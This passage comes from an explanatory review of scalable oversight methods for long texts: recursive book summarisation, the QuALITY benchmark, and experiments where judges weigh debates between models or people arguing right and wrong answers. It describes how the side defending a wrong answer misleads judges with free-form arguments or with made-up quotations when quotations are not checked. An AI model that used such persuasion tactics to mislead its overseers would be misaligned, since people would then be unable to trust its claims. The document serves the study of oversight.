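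People trained the model by writing a summary for a single step or choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the model's direct input, which was a short stretch of the book at the lowest level and only other summaries at higher levels. Reading a piece and comparing two summaries of it took about four minutes, while reading a whole book took more than 12 hours.

Wu and colleagues needed people who had read the books to find out whether these local judgments had produced good summaries. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries were better.

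Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5. On average, the readers rated the models' summaries well below those written by people. The book summaries also scored lower than the model's output at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. The scores for books and single steps are only roughly comparable, because someone who has just read a whole novel may rate a summary more strictly than someone who has read two pages of it.

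### How an error passes every check

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A person with the same passage could reasonably approve this. Judges at later levels don't see the scene, and a summary that repeats the proposal is faithful to the input they are given. The final summary can therefore contain a proposal that Austen didn't write, even if every judge is right about the step they checked.

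Omissions go unnoticed in the same way. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which small signs of love or resentment build up over many chapters. Each sign is too minor to include in the summary of its passage, so the theme is lost before anyone judges the final step. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Ordinary mistakes also add up from one step to the next. If each of four steps introduced an error into one statement in ten and no step corrected an earlier mistake, about a third of the statements in the final summary would be wrong.

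One of the published summaries shows which errors a person can notice without the book. In Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches as a ghost while her family and her best friend, Mo, cope with the aftermath. In the AI summary, Mo dies in the crash but later attends a wedding, a contradiction anyone might notice. The summary also makes Oz the brother of Vance, when he is Finn's brother and Vance is her sister's boyfriend. Only someone who knew the book could catch that error. The readers gave this summary 2 out of 7 overall and 1.5 for accuracy.

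Wu and colleagues considered letting judges go back to the original text when a step's input was confusing, but decided against it, partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens. Current models can take in more, but a judge who goes back to the book still has to spend time reading it.

### QuALITY: questions that skimming doesn't answer

Debate is another way to help a judge who hasn't read the text. Two opponents who have the text argue for different answers to a question about it, and the judge picks one. Testing whether this works requires questions whose answers are known but hard for the judge to find alone.

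Most of the experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection built from 381 texts, mainly science fiction stories, averaging 5,159 tokens. Writers read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Three or five other people then read the text and answered with no time limit. Another five had the text for only 40 seconds, enough to skim it or search for a word. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if most of the full readers agreed on an answer and found the question clear. They classed it as hard if most of the skimmers got it wrong. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 are hard. On a sample, the majority answer of three new readers was right for 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones.

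A question can defeat skimmers without requiring much of the text. The full readers also estimated how much context each question needed.

| Context needed | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence or two | 19% | 26% |
| A long paragraph or two | 55% | 52% |
| At least a third of the text | 26% | 22% |

The two columns are so similar that a "hard" question seems to be mostly one whose relevant paragraph is difficult to find in 40 seconds. These estimates are rough, since the readers agreed on them only slightly more than expected by chance (alpha 0.12). But *L-Eval* (2023), which reused 202 of the questions, also found that extracting paragraphs was enough to answer most questions in the collection. In NoCha, by contrast, nearly half of the labelled pairs needed the whole book.

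### Arguments that didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran the first and simplest experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, using at most 500 characters and one to three supporting quotations. Workers on Mechanical Turk then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All of them could look at the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments.

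The quotations helped, but the arguments didn't, possibly because neither writer had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments, recruited better judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Judges who saw arguments and counter-arguments were right slightly less often than those who saw only the story and quotations, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

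### Debates about a story the judge cannot see

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, withheld the story from the judge. Their debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could question them and decide when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round. The questions were hard, and people who had read the full QuALITY texts said that answering them required more than a sentence or two of context.

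In a comparison set-up called consultancy, other judges dealt with a single adviser, who was assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. The adviser had twice as much space per turn, so the judge could receive as much text as in a debate.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with models. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. The 21 human judges, selected from 30 after training, answered 47 questions. Letting them question the debaters, rather than only read the transcript, made no difference to their accuracy.

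The table compares the experiments. The figures in the first row are ranges because Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions. The second row leaves out abstentions and uses the judgments made under the weaker incentive to abstain.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds | Story only: 63–70%; with quotations: 72–74% | 68–72% |
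| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to 5 minutes | With quotations: 81% | 78% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | One adviser: 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | Quotations only | One adviser: 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | No help: 60%; one adviser: 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | Quotations only | No help: 48%; one adviser: 54% | 76% |

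The ten-point advantage of debate over a single adviser is only just statistically significant with human debaters (p = 0.04), and there was no advantage with GPT-4. GPT-4 defended wrong answers badly, so it did little harm as a single adviser, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Khan and colleagues, who used a newer model and a method for selecting its arguments, found a clear benefit from debate.

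The single adviser is a deliberately harsh comparison, because few people would consult a model that is wrong half the time. When Khan and colleagues gave a model the story and asked it the question directly, it was right 92.5% of the time, more often than people who judged debates. Asking the model would therefore have been better for someone who only wanted correct answers, but debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that the model is trying to answer truthfully.

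### What changed, and what the quotations did

The failed and successful experiments differ in several ways, including the number of rounds and the training of the judges. The most important difference is probably what judges had to work with when there was no debate. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges already had the story and well-chosen quotations without the arguments. In the study by Khan and colleagues, unaided judges had only the question and two answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls this a weak baseline, because a debate also gives judges information about the text.

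The results are therefore compatible. Debate can show someone who has no access to a story the relevant parts of it, but arguments may add nothing for someone who already has those parts.

Quotations helped judges more than arguments did in both sets of experiments. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, adding quotations to the story raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding arguments to the quotations lowered it by 2 to 5. Khan and colleagues tried debates with only arguments, only quotations, and both. Their model judge did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone, because free text made it easier for the side with the wrong answer to mislead. Of the 16 human judges who replied to their survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

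Debate works only if the judge can trust the quotations. In both successful studies, software marked the quotations that matched the story word for word. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge without the story could not tell. They limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can supply verified evidence.

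A genuine quotation can mislead if the next paragraph of the text contradicts it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that paragraph, but a judge with only one adviser has to guess that it exists. In Michael and colleagues' study, human advisers working alone quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, but their judges were less accurate. In 52% of the wrong decisions by these judges, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence from them.

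### Later tests, with and without a hidden text

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) ran debates on QuALITY and other tasks with models of different strengths. The overseeing model did better as its general ability rose, but greater ability did not help the model trying to mislead it. Both sides were models, so the results don't show how well a person would oversee a stronger debater.

Other studies tested debate without hiding a text from the judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consulting a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

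In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of debates about little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges chose the right one of two statements 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. A single adviser made no significant difference. The improvement after debate is encouraging, but guessing would score 50%, and the judges were still far less accurate than judges given verified quotations from a story. The lack of quotations may not fully explain that gap, because the topics and judges also differed.

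When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. According to Carro and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate doesn't consistently beat answering directly when the judge and debaters have the same information.

Carro and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on summaries, where a judge has to assess many claims about the same text. After a debate on one statement, the judges answered a question about a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers describe as a benefit that transfers. But their test gives p = 1.0, so the data provide no real evidence of transfer, and a judge may need a separate debate for every claim.

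### From short stories to novels

The stories in the successful experiments are roughly 5,000 words long. Human debaters revealed 3.5% of a story on average, or about 1,000 characters. That much text would be about 0.2% of an average NoCha novel.

That could still be enough for a claim that one or two passages settle, and might even be enough for one that a chapter supports and a later chapter overturns, such as the claim that Miss Havisham pays for Pip's education as a gentleman. One debater would quote Pip's mistaken belief, and the other would have good reason to quote Magwitch. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study saw all quotations in story order, so they could have told which came later. Debate also suits some false claims that an event happens, such as the claim that Patricia confronts June in *Yellowface*, because the debater defending the claim has to produce the scene.

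We have much less reason to expect the gains to carry over to claims that depend on the whole book. If two debaters disagree about whether a character grows kinder over 400 pages, both can find genuine quotations, and the judge can't tell which are typical. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong. In 26% of them, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. They don't report how common such questions were in the debates that judges got right, so we can't tell from these figures how much less accurate judges were on such questions.

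The debaters would also have to find the evidence in a much longer text. Even with stories of about 7,000 tokens, the side with the right answer contributed to 67% of the mistaken verdicts by choosing poor quotations. Models have improved since then, but none of these experiments used a novel.

The judge's task is also easier in a debate between two answers, because the judge knows that exactly one is right and only has to decide which side has the better evidence. Claims in a summary are judged one at a time, and a claim may be only partly supported, as many in FABLES were. If one debater had to argue that such a claim was faithful and the other that it was unfaithful, neither would be right.

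Debates also take time to read. Khan and colleagues limited each one to 900 words. At 260 words a minute, a reader would need about 83 minutes for debates of that length on all 24 claims in a typical FABLES summary, compared with more than six hours for an average NoCha novel. Debates on the roughly 120 claims in all five summaries of a book would take about seven hours, longer than reading the novel.
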